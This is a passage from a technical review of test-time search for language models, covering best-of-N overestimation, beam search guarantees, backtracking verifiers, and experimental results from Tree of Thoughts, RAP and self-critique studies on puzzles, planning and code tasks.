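A verifier's scores usually contain some error, so a program that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a candidate whose score is too high. Suppose 15 wrong answers are equally bad and each score has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring wrong answer will be overrated by about 1.7 on average. If there is only one correct answer, its score will not be inflated on average.

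Thrun and Schwartz described this effect in 1993 in reinforcement learning, where programs repeatedly choose the action with the highest estimated value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated a related effect with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As they increased N in best-of-N, the true quality of the selected answers eventually fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

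Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse overestimation in beam search. They consider one selection among $n$ candidates, of which exactly one is correct. Its true quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$. Every score has independent Gaussian noise (errors that follow a bell curve) with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. For large $n$, the best-scoring wrong candidate is overrated by about

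$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

Dalal and colleagues expect search to help as long as this is smaller than $\Delta$, which gives a largest useful number of candidates:

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, the limit is about 8 candidates. Halving the noise raises it to nearly 3,000, so improving the verifier can help far more than widening the search. The approximation is conservative for small pools. For 15 wrong candidates, it puts the overestimate at 2.3σ, while the true value is about 1.7σ.

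One study tested beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width $k$, the program chose among $k^2$ candidates at each step. When it scored candidates by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns its own text higher probability, going from width 1 to width 4 left one model's accuracy at about 71% but lowered the others, from 59.7% to 54.3% and from 42.4% to 38.5%. With a trained process reward model, accuracy rose for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. In one biology problem, perplexity scoring chose a wrong path over the correct one by 0.009, and in 44% of the selections in that subject the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart.

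The experiment is good evidence that a better scorer supports a wider search, but weak evidence for the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, and accuracy with the reward model was highest at width 4, the widest they tried. Perplexity may also favour fluent text over correct text, which would be a consistent bias rather than random noise.

The assumption of a single correct candidate also matters greatly. In real sampling, doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the number of correct ones. If the share of correct candidates stays the same and all scores have the same Gaussian noise, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is correct, so selection keeps improving as the pool grows, even though the winning score is increasingly inflated. Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as conservative and accept that search may keep helping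 beyond it. More samples make the result worse only if some wrong answers have unusually large scoring errors.

Deeper search makes overestimation worse. A tree with four branches at each position has 4 end points after one step and 64 after three. If a program takes the highest of 64 independent noisy scores, the overestimate is about $\sqrt{3}$ times as large as with 4. A deeper search also gives the program more chances to drop the correct path. If each selection keeps that path with probability 95%, the path remains after eight selections 66% of the time and after twenty only 36% of the time. Dalal and others found that deeper tree search with learned scores could make decisions worse. Averaging scores over many visits, as Monte Carlo tree search does, reduces random errors but not a verifier's consistent bias toward a certain kind of wrong answer.

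### How far best-of-N can move the output

Best-of-N changes which answers the system returns, but it can make any answer at most $N$ times as likely. An answer has to be among the $N$ samples to be returned, and if the model gives it with probability $q$, the chance of that is at most $Nq$.

A related limit uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, taken over the new distribution. To calculate it for best-of-N, give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. For one random answer, every rank is equally likely. The highest of N ranks has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/N$. The divergence is therefore

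$$\ln N+(N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right)=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

When a verifier picks the best of N sampled answers, the KL divergence of the output distribution from the model's original distribution is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. The divergence equals this limit if no two answers have the same score and no single answer has a noticeable probability. The limit is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so it grows more and more slowly as N increases. It is the same for a good verifier and a bad one, so it doesn't indicate whether the change is an improvement.

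Selecting at every step can move the output much further. The divergences of successive steps add up, so choosing the best of 4 at each of eight steps can reach a total of 8 × 0.64, or about 5.1. Best-of-N would need about 440 complete answers to move the output that far. The large gain in the opening example comes from this larger shift, but a flawed verifier can also push the output towards bad answers.

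### Guarantees for best-of-N

Theorems about these methods usually limit the regret, meaning the difference in true reward between the best answer and the one the method returns. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-N with an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's own answers, and let $C$ be one divided by the probability that the generator gives the best answer. As He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, summarise the result, the regret is at most of the order of

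$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

As N grows, the left-hand term falls because the samples are more likely to include the best answer, and the right-hand term rises because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Ignoring the logarithm, the best N is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so it is larger when the reward model is better or the problem is harder.

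The rising term reflects the fact that a reward model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a few answers, which larger samples are more likely to include. For example, a model with a typical error of only 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, could overrate one answer in 2,500 by 0.5 if it made no other errors. The chance of drawing that answer rises from 0.04% with one sample to 63% with 2,500. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which the regret of best-of-N is at least about $0.17\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, so a more careful proof could not remove the growth with N.

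One remedy, used by a method called Best-of-Majority, is to discard rarely sampled answers before applying the reward model. The bound that He and colleagues quote for this method does not get worse with more samples. But the method needs enough samples for the best answer to appear repeatedly, and that number can grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

### Guarantees for beam search

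He and colleagues prove guarantees for a form of beam search that uses the generator's own probabilities to score partial answers. The search applies a reward model only to the complete answers left at the end. It has no direct access to the probabilities, so it estimates them by sampling the next token many times.

Ordinary beam search can waste many samples under these conditions. Let $C_{\max}$ be one divided by the lowest probability of any correct token along the best answer. He and colleagues construct a problem in which beam search discards the best answer at least half the time if it draws no more than $C_{\max}^2/16$ samples per position. Rare tokens drawn too often by chance crowd out the correct one. Dropping tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold reduces the required number to roughly $C_{\max}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on length. If $C_{\max}$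 is 100, the requirement falls from something like $100^2$ samples to something like 100. The total number of samples then grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the answer's length.

The theorem sets the threshold using the probability of the correct token, which a real system doesn't know. He and colleagues suggest a fixed fraction of the most common token's frequency instead, but the proof doesn't cover this version.

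The assumption called prefix competitiveness is much more restrictive. It requires the beginning of the best answer, at every length, to have a higher average log probability per token than any other text of that length, by at least a fixed margin. For texts that differ only in their last token, this means that the correct token is always the most likely one, so a program that could read the probabilities would find the best answer without any search by taking the most likely token every time. The theorem is about estimating the model's probabilities from samples, and it doesn't cover problems on which the model gives a wrong first step the highest probability, such as the fatal openings in the Game of 24. He and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary. Without it, there is a problem on which beam search with a single beam loses the best answer at least three quarters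 of the time, however many samples it draws.

The reward model also limits the result. Even when the best answer reaches the final comparison, the bound includes an error of $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ again refers to the whole answer and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error. More samples and more beams don't reduce this term. For eight steps that each have probability 0.5 and a typical error of 0.01, it is 0.32. For twenty steps it is above 1, so the bound no longer limits anything. He and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so although beam search avoids an exponential amount of search to find the answer, the error in recognising it may still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

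### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

Rohatgi and colleagues study verifiers that score partial answers. Their ideal score is the partial answer's value, which for right-or-wrong problems is the probability that the generator will reach a correct answer from there. With exact values, a program that can examine every possible next step could solve any such problem that the generator has some chance of solving, by always choosing the step with the highest value. This works because the value of a partial answer is the average value of its possible next steps, so at least one of them has a value at least as high.

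This does not carry over to answers with partial credit. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, one opening guarantees a tiny reward, while another gives an even smaller chance of the full reward. Beam search with exact values fills its beam with continuations of the safe opening and misses the full reward. Sampling answers in proportion to their reward would find it about a third of the time.

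Learned values contain errors, which can build up even when each is small. Suppose the generator writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no *c*. The verifier rejects every *c* but overrates positions that end in *a* by 10%. A search that samples each step in proportion to the verifier's score will write *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 steps, that bias is larger than the normal random variation. All the answers in this example are still correct, so the error reduces their variety but not their accuracy.

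In another example, the verifier's scores arrive one step late, so they can't help choose the current step, but they do show whether the previous one was bad. They can therefore help only a program that is able to go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, therefore lets the program delete its last step at random. At each move it gives every possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the verifier's score for the position it leads to. Going back has a weight equal to the score of the current position. Suppose that score is 0.4, and there are two equally likely next steps with scores of 0.7 and 0.1. The weights are 0.35 and 0.05 for going forward and 0.4 for going back, so the program goes back half the time. If the next steps scored only 0.15 and 0.05, the current position would look overrated, and the program would go back 80% of the time.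 (It also stays where it is with probability one half on every move, which the proof requires.)

Over a long run, the program spends time at each complete answer in proportion to the generator's probability for that answer multiplied by the answer's final score. The scores of partial answers cancel out, so errors in them can slow the search but don't change which complete answers it favours, provided the final check is exact.

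The main theorem assumes an exact final check and scores for partial answers that are always within a fixed factor of the true value. For an answer of $H$ steps, the program needs roughly $H^2$ moves per run and may need about $H$ runs before one ends at a complete answer. The total of about $H^3$ moves is large for long answers but grows far more slowly than an exponential. Another theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average over correct answers, and doesn't require an exact final check. It allows many more moves, of order $H^5$, and guarantees only that the method gives most typical correct answers a reasonable probability. Best-of-N can then choose among several outputs.

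Accuracy within a fixed factor is a strict requirement. If a position has a 1% chance of success and the factor is 2, the verifier must score it between 0.5% and 2%. It must score a dead end at exactly zero. Ordinary training makes scores accurate in absolute terms, so a verifier might score both the 1% position and the dead end at 3% and still have a low average error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that limiting absolute error is not enough for any efficient method to give a useful guarantee. In their experiments, VGB often matched the intended mix of answers better than forward-only sampling, though it usually needed more computation. The tasks were small, such as completing strings of 32 brackets and writing test cases for a simple Python function.

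## Demonstrations on puzzles and planning problems

In May 2023, two research groups each published a tree search over a frozen language model. Tree of Thoughts used GPT-4 on number puzzles and crosswords. RAP used LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model, on block-stacking puzzles, arithmetic and logic. Nobody had measured how often these models misjudged a partial answer, so nobody could use a theorem to predict whether the searches would work.

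### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a collection that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. They compared tree search with several simpler methods, including chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps (here, three equations) before it answers.

| Method | Games solved |
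|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten attempts, with feedback on whether each was correct | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, picked with the true answer | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked with the true answer | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one position per level | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five positions per level | 74% |

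The paper's summary compares 4% with 74%, but 49% is a better baseline. It is the pass@100 for chain of thought, which anyone with an arithmetic checker could achieve in practice. The 100 chains also used about as much generated text as the tree search. Against this baseline, the search added 25 percentage points.

If every chain had a 4% chance of success on every game, 100 chains would solve about 98% of the games. They solved only half, so GPT-4's successes must have been concentrated on some games. The tree search solved at least 25 games that none of the 100 chains solved. This fits the finding that about 60% of chains had failed after the first equation.

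The program achieved most of its improvement over a single chain even when it kept only one position per level. It solved 45% of the games this way, although it could only choose among several proposed equations and could not return to a rejected one.

GPT-4 also did some of the solving while scoring positions, because whenever one of its trial calculations reached 24, it had found the rest of the solution. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the search covered about 70 positions per game, with three scoring samples for each.

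Yao and colleagues also tried tree search with the weaker GPT-3.5, which solved 19% of the games when given three worked examples, instead of one, of how to propose steps. The system solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, and 31% when the roles were reversed. Compared with using GPT-4 for both roles, using GPT-3.5 as the generator lowered the success rate by 43 percentage points, while using it as the verifier lowered the rate by only 10.

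Search helped much less on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simpler tree search with voting raised accuracy from 86% to 90%. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which mostly test factual knowledge, accuracy rose from 82% to 83%.

### Crosswords and short passages

Yao and colleagues tested their depth-first search on 20 mini crosswords, each with a 5 × 5 grid and ten clues. The baseline figures are averages over ten samples per puzzle.

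| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search, best board picked with the true answer | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The search reached the full solution to seven puzzles, but the program returned only four of them because it chose the deepest board it had found, which was not always the correct one.

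Pruning helped on average, but it also removed correct branches. Without it, the search reached the solution in four puzzles but returned only one of those solutions. The search with pruning could not solve three of those four puzzles within its 100 steps, either because GPT-4 had wrongly judged a clue impossible or because the search used up its steps on other branches.

Removing backtracking reduced word accuracy on the crosswords from 60% to 20%, but that version also stopped after 20 steps instead of 100, so the lack of backtracking may not explain the whole drop. The Game of 24 experiments also tested generating many complete answers and checking them, but the crossword experiments did not. The crossword results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the tree and how much came from making more attempts.

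In a third task, GPT-4 had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage in which each paragraph ended with a given sentence. GPT-4 also rated the results, giving passages from tree search an average of 7.56 out of 10 and those from chain of thought 6.93. Some of the researchers compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which, and they preferred tree search in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21. But passages that GPT-4 wrote directly and then revised averaged 7.67, so this gain in rating did not require tree search.

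### RAP: one model as agent and world model

RAP uses the language model both as an agent, which proposes or rates actions, and as a world model, which predicts their effects. If the action is to pick up a brown block, the model should write that the hand now holds the block and that the block is no longer on the table. The program uses this reply to update its description of the scene, then asks about the next action. This lets it look several moves ahead without a simulator, but one wrong prediction can make the rest of the branch irrelevant.

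Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld puzzles with at most five blocks. They grouped the puzzles by the smallest number of actions needed to solve them: 30 needed two, 57 needed four and 114 needed six.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
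| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

In one puzzle, the orange block had to end up on the red one, and another condition had to hold. Chain of thought put the orange block in place immediately, which made the other condition impossible to satisfy. RAP made the same mistake in its early iterations, but in later ones it tried different opening moves and found a plan that worked.

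Hao and colleagues emphasise that RAP beat GPT-4 by a third, with an average of 64% against about 48%. Nearly all of this lead came from the shorter puzzles. On the six-step puzzles, RAP solved about 48 and GPT-4 about 46. The comparison is also between a weak model using RAP's search system and a strong model, GPT-4, writing a single plan without it.

A larger test used Llama-2 70B on the full set of 602 puzzles, some of which need twelve steps. RAP with ten iterations solved 51% and chain of thought 5%. When the program received the number of steps each puzzle needed and worked examples of the same length, RAP solved 65% and chain of thought 8%. On the twelve-step puzzles, this help raised RAP's success rate from 9% to 32%, while chain of thought solved none in either case.

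### What the scaffolds supplied

RAP's Blocksworld scaffold lists the legal moves and counts the goal conditions met. With five blocks there are never more than five legal moves, so the agent only has to rate a short list. The scaffold also adds a very large reward when a predicted position meets every goal condition, which ensures that it selects the plan that leads there.

These two aids greatly simplify the puzzle. With at most five legal moves per step, there are no more than 15,625 sequences of six moves, and an ordinary program that knew the rules could try them all almost instantly. The puzzles could therefore be solved without the language model, although the model did affect how well this search worked.

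Hao and colleagues measured that effect by changing the reward. The figures below are probably for the four-step puzzles, since the standard setting's 88% success rate matches the main results.

| Reward used in the search | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The model's judgement of whether the step is correct | 14% |
| Goal conditions met | 21% |
| Probability the model gives to the action | 46% |
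| Action probability and goal conditions met | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

The tree search achieved almost nothing without a reward, even though the program still listed the legal moves. Using the model's action probabilities as the reward raised success by 44 points, using the goal count raised it by 19, and using both raised it by 86. The model's preferences among moves were therefore useful, but its explicit judgement of each step was a much weaker guide.

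The program also presented each new position to the model as a fresh puzzle, without the earlier moves, so the end of a long plan looked like a short puzzle. In the larger test, it also shortened the worked examples to match the number of steps left. Hao and colleagues report that this helped considerably, especially on harder puzzles.

On GSM8K, RAP had no list of legal moves and no measure of distance from the goal. The model proposed sub-questions and answered them, and the reward was based on agreement among repeated answers and the model's judgement of whether a sub-question was useful. RAP reached 48.6% with ten iterations, while self-consistency reached 46.8% with ten samples, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Combining the answers from all ten iterations raised RAP's score to 51.6%. But each iteration samples several sub-questions and answers, so ten iterations generate considerably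 more text than ten self-consistency samples.

RAP did better on PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises in which the model must reach a conclusion by applying given rules one at a time. It produced a fully correct proof for 78.8% of 500 exercises, compared with 64.8% for a single chain of thought. The reward was the model's own judgement, so self-evaluation can be a useful guide when each step is simple enough to judge. RAP also got 94.2% of the true-or-false conclusions right, compared with 89.8% for self-consistency with 20 samples, but the two methods were not compared on whole proofs.

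Tree of Thoughts gave GPT-4 less direct help. Its program copied the numbers left after each step into the next prompt, so GPT-4 faced a smaller puzzle each time instead of keeping track of a long calculation. The program did not list the legal equations or calculate whether 24 was still reachable.

After each word, the crossword program also worked out which letters were now fixed in each remaining answer and wrote them into the clues, with blanks for the rest. This is hard for a language model to do alone because it processes text in tokens that often contain several letters. The single-answer methods did not have this aid, which may account for part of the increase in word accuracy from 15.6% to 60%.

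### Evidence of capability and evidence of planning

A solved puzzle is good evidence that the frozen weights can support the solution, provided that random steps would rarely have solved it. A Game of 24 puzzle has at most 4,572 positions after one, two or three equations, and the tree search looked at about 70 of them, or 1.5%. It solved 74% of the games, so GPT-4's proposals and scores must have been much better than random, unless the typical game has a very large number of solutions. Running the same search with random legal equations would have settled whether they were, but Yao and colleagues did not do this.

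Such results can't show that the model itself planned. Planning involves comparing several courses of action, predicting their consequences and returning to an alternative when one fails. In both systems, the model (GPT-4 or LLaMA-33B) did part of this when prompted, by suggesting moves, predicting what would follow and judging how promising the result was. But the program decided when to do each step, stored the alternatives and went back to them. Planning is therefore a better description of the whole system than of the model, although Hao and colleagues describe RAP as giving language models an ability to reason that resembles human planning.

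The language models also contributed to these results. Adding LLaMA-33B's action probabilities to the goal count more than quadrupled RAP's success rate, and Tree of Thoughts solved less than half as many puzzles when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the generator. Later experiments with sound verifiers on the same kinds of puzzle isolate the model's contribution more clearly than either demonstration.

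### Later replications

Other researchers have confirmed that tree search can help on the Game of 24, but usually with smaller gains. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) ran Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 games and solved 37% with one position per level and 56% with five, compared with 45% and 74% originally. The 18-point gap with five positions is larger than chance would usually produce in 100 games, so the two versions probably differed in some important detail. Accounting for uncertainty in the scores raised the result from 56% to 65%.

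In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open Llama 3 models. They changed the prompts because the models did not understand the task well as originally presented. With the 70-billion-parameter model in both roles, tree search solved 33.8% of games, compared with 10.4% for chain of thought. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it solved 1.3%, slightly fewer than the 2.3% for direct answers.

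The scaffold caused part of the small model's problem. After writing three correct equations, the model still has to combine them into one expression, and smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead. All the models had difficulty finding good early steps. Even for the largest, fewer than a quarter of the distinct equations it proposed at each of the first two steps could still lead to 24.

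Chen and colleagues conclude that the generator matters more than the verifier. Their figures support this when the verifier is at least moderately capable. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, switching to the 8-billion-parameter verifier left success almost unchanged at 33.4%, but a 2-billion-parameter verifier reduced it to 10.8% and eliminated nearly all of the gain over chain of thought.

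Another test used Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver must work out which are which. Tree search raised the larger model's success rate from 40.4% to 52.0%. A puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers, so there is less to search than in the Game of 24.

Li re-ran both systems with newer models. On 100 MATH problems, Qwen3-32B scored 79% with chain of thought and 87% with a version of Tree of Thoughts, but the running time increased from 1.6 to 21 hours. On 100 GSM8K problems, chain of thought scored 96% and tree search scored 98%.

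RAP raised the base LLaMA3-8B model's GSM8K score from 32% to 61%, but the instruction-tuned version scored 68% with a single reasoning chain. Search therefore achieved much of the improvement that instruction tuning did, but used far more computation per problem. On Blocksworld, RAP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved five of ten puzzles for $8.86 in total, while a method without tree search solved two for $0.55. Ten puzzles are too few to establish that RAP was better.

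### Tree search with limited tokens

The original demonstrations mostly reported success at a fixed search size. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) examined how different token limits affect two later methods of the same kind. DPTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. SSDP builds on DPTS but merges branches whose text has a similar meaning. When it merges one branch into another, it permanently discards the first branch's unexplored continuations. They tested both methods on mathematics problems rather than puzzles, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

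The table gives the share of problems for which the search completed at least one answer, right or wrong:

| Problems and model | DPTS, 3,000 tokens | DPTS, 10,000 tokens | SSDP, 3,000 tokens | SSDP, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| MATH, 8B | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, 8B | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

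DPTS starts slowly because it explores many branches before its value estimates become reliable. With the small model on MATH, it got 23.4% of problems right at the lowest token limit and 45.5% at the highest. At the lowest limit, it completed an answer for only 29.4% of problems, so most of its failures were unfinished searches. It also used about 4,000 tokens on average when the limit was 3,000, because the program checked the total only after each batch of steps.

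SSDP often finds an answer quickly but then has nothing left to explore. It used about 2,000 tokens on average whatever the limit. At the lowest limit, 1,308 of the small model's 1,319 searches on GSM8K ended because no open branches remained, and higher limits hardly changed this. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the small model represents different ideas too similarly, so a fixed similarity threshold merges distinct steps. They did not try other thresholds, and a stricter one might prevent much of the problem.

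Their results are good evidence that a larger token budget helps only if the search procedure can use it. They don't show whether either search was worth using, because neither was compared with repeated sampling. In Li's runs, LLaMA3-8B answered 68% of 100 GSM8K problems correctly with single chains of about 200 tokens each. SSDP scored 57% with a closely related 8-billion-parameter model and about ten times as many tokens. This is not a controlled comparison, because the prompts and model versions differed, but a budget of 3,000 tokens would have been enough for about 15 chains of the length in Li's runs.

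## Experiments that replace the verifier or remove parts of the loop

Tree of Thoughts and RAP tested only some parts of their systems separately. Other researchers built similar systems and changed one part at a time. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used GPT-4 and CodeLlama-13B, which are now several generations old, so their success rates are out of date, but the experiments still show how errors in one part affect the rest. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 have changed some of the conclusions about self-evaluation.

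### GPT-4 as its own critic

In a self-critique loop, a program asks a model for a complete answer, then asks the same model whether the answer is correct and, if not, what is wrong with it. If the model approves, the program returns the answer. Otherwise, it adds the answer and the criticism to the prompt and asks for another attempt. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran this loop with GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier. Finally, they kept the verifier but removed the criticism, so the program sent the same prompt repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer.

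The experiments used 100 problems from each of four tasks: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. The Game of 24 problems were the ones Yao and colleagues had used. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a small network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names, such as "succumb".

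| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, verdict only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error reported | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors reported | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
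| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 25 times | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique clearly lowered performance on graph colouring and raised it on Blocksworld. The differences on the other two tasks were small enough to be due to chance. With a sound verifier, the same generator did better on every task, although the gains on Mystery Blocksworld were small.

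GPT-4 made different mistakes as a verifier on different tasks:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, often because it wrongly reported a connection between two points of the same colour. The loop then continued, and if GPT-4 never approved an answer, the program returned the last attempt, which was usually worse than the first. Blocksworld was the only task on which GPT-4 both accepted most correct answers and was often right on its first attempt.

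### From error rates to wrong answers

GPT-4's verdicts on the Game of 24 were right 87% of the time, which sounds good enough to be useful. The formula for the first accepted answer shows why it isn't. GPT-4 solves 5% of games in one attempt, accepts 79.3% of correct answers and accepts 10.4% of wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right should be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.793}{0.05 \times 0.793 + 0.95 \times 0.104} \approx 0.29$$

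Wrong answers outnumber correct ones 19 to 1, so even a low false acceptance rate lets through more wrong answers than correct ones.

The real loop did far worse than 29%. One likely reason is that Stechly and colleagues measured the error rates on 4,100 expressions, only 100 of which were GPT-4's own attempts. They constructed the others, for example by changing one number in a correct solution. GPT-4 correctly judged 83% to 96% of the constructed wrong expressions, depending on how they were made, but only 71% of its own attempts. If most of its mistakes on its own attempts were false acceptances, it accepted close to 30% of its own wrong answers, and the formula gives about 12%. The formula also overestimates the result here because 5% is an average over easier and harder games.

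The self-critique loop's success depended heavily on the verification prompt. In the main experiment, GPT-4 had to give the value of the expression and its verdict immediately. When a different prompt told it to work through the check in writing, it accepted only 0.2% of wrong expressions and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. The loop then solved 32% of games, up from 3% and close to the 38% it had reached with a sound verifier. The written checks took 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of verification.

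This result, which Stechly and colleagues report in an appendix, weakens their general conclusion. GPT-4 could check its own answers to simple arithmetic, but the original prompt didn't bring that ability out. Written checks did not fix the loop's failures on the other tasks, where it solved no graph colouring problems, 53% of Blocksworld problems and 5% of Mystery Blocksworld problems.

### Criticism or more attempts

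A loop can help because the criticism improves the next attempt, or because the model gets more attempts. On the Game of 24 and graph colouring, resampling with the same prompt did about as well as the loops with detailed feedback, at least with 25 samples. Each attempt also used fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with a history of failures. Stechly and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gains to having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

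Blocksworld fits this explanation less well. The success rate was 60% when the verifier gave only a verdict and 87% when it also reported the first error. The 27-point difference on 100 problems is too large to be chance. Resampling reached only 72% with 25 attempts. The error reports identified the illegal action and its unmet condition, so some of the gain came from information about the rules that the verifier passed to GPT-4.

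In an earlier Blocksworld study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found a smaller difference, with 74% success from verdicts alone and 86% from error reports on 50 problems. They too found that self-critique raised GPT-4's success from 40% to 55%, compared with 88% for a sound checker. They point out that even the 15-point gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than from GPT-4's judgement.

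In the same study, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, or 84%, but Valmeekam and colleagues counted only the final plan in each run. A run normally ended when GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the count left out invalid plans that it had correctly rejected earlier. The runs averaged 3.48 plans each, or about 348 in total, and GPT-4 accepted 92 of them. If the roughly 256 rejected plans were all invalid, it accepted only about 13% of invalid plans. The 84% figure describes only the final plans, so using it as the verifier's error rate in the formula would be a mistake. It matters more to a user that 38 of the 92 accepted plans, or 41%, were wrong.

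### A verifier with adjustable accuracy

Replacing GPT-4 with a sound verifier compares only two levels of accuracy. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen and colleagues simulated the levels in between. Their verifier looked up the correct result to compute a true score $s$ for each candidate, then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and the reversed score, $1-s$, otherwise. Changing $\tau$ let them vary the verifier's accuracy while keeping the generator the same.

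The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for questions from the Spider and Bird collections, and short Python programs for GSM8K arithmetic problems. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the verifier. Re-ranking was best-of-N with five samples. Iterative correction revised the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search was a form of MCTS that built a program one line or clause at a time, completed each partial program and scored the completed versions.

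Re-ranking improved steadily as the verifier became more accurate. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when accuracy was 80% or lower, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the verifier was perfect. On the database tasks, all three methods needed a verifier that was about 80% accurate to beat a single answer.

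This is partly because the tree search gave each step the highest score of any completion that started from it. Suppose a step leads only to wrong programs and the search completes it five times. With a verifier that is right 80% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five gets a false high score. At 90% accuracy the chance is still 41%. After a false high score, the search follows that step and rarely returns to the alternatives.

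Chen and colleagues then used language models as verifiers. The table shows the percentage of Spider questions answered correctly. CodeLlama-13B scored 62.3% when it wrote one query, taking the most likely token at each step.

| Verifier | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, with results of running the query | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
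| CodeLlama-13B trained as a verifier, with results of running the query | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Simulated perfect verifier | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

With self-evaluation, every method did worse than a single answer, partly because CodeLlama-13B often chose queries that would not run. When the program ran each query, rejected those that failed and gave the verifier the results, re-ranking improved by 8 percentage points. The generator and search procedure did not change, so the gain came from the better verifier.

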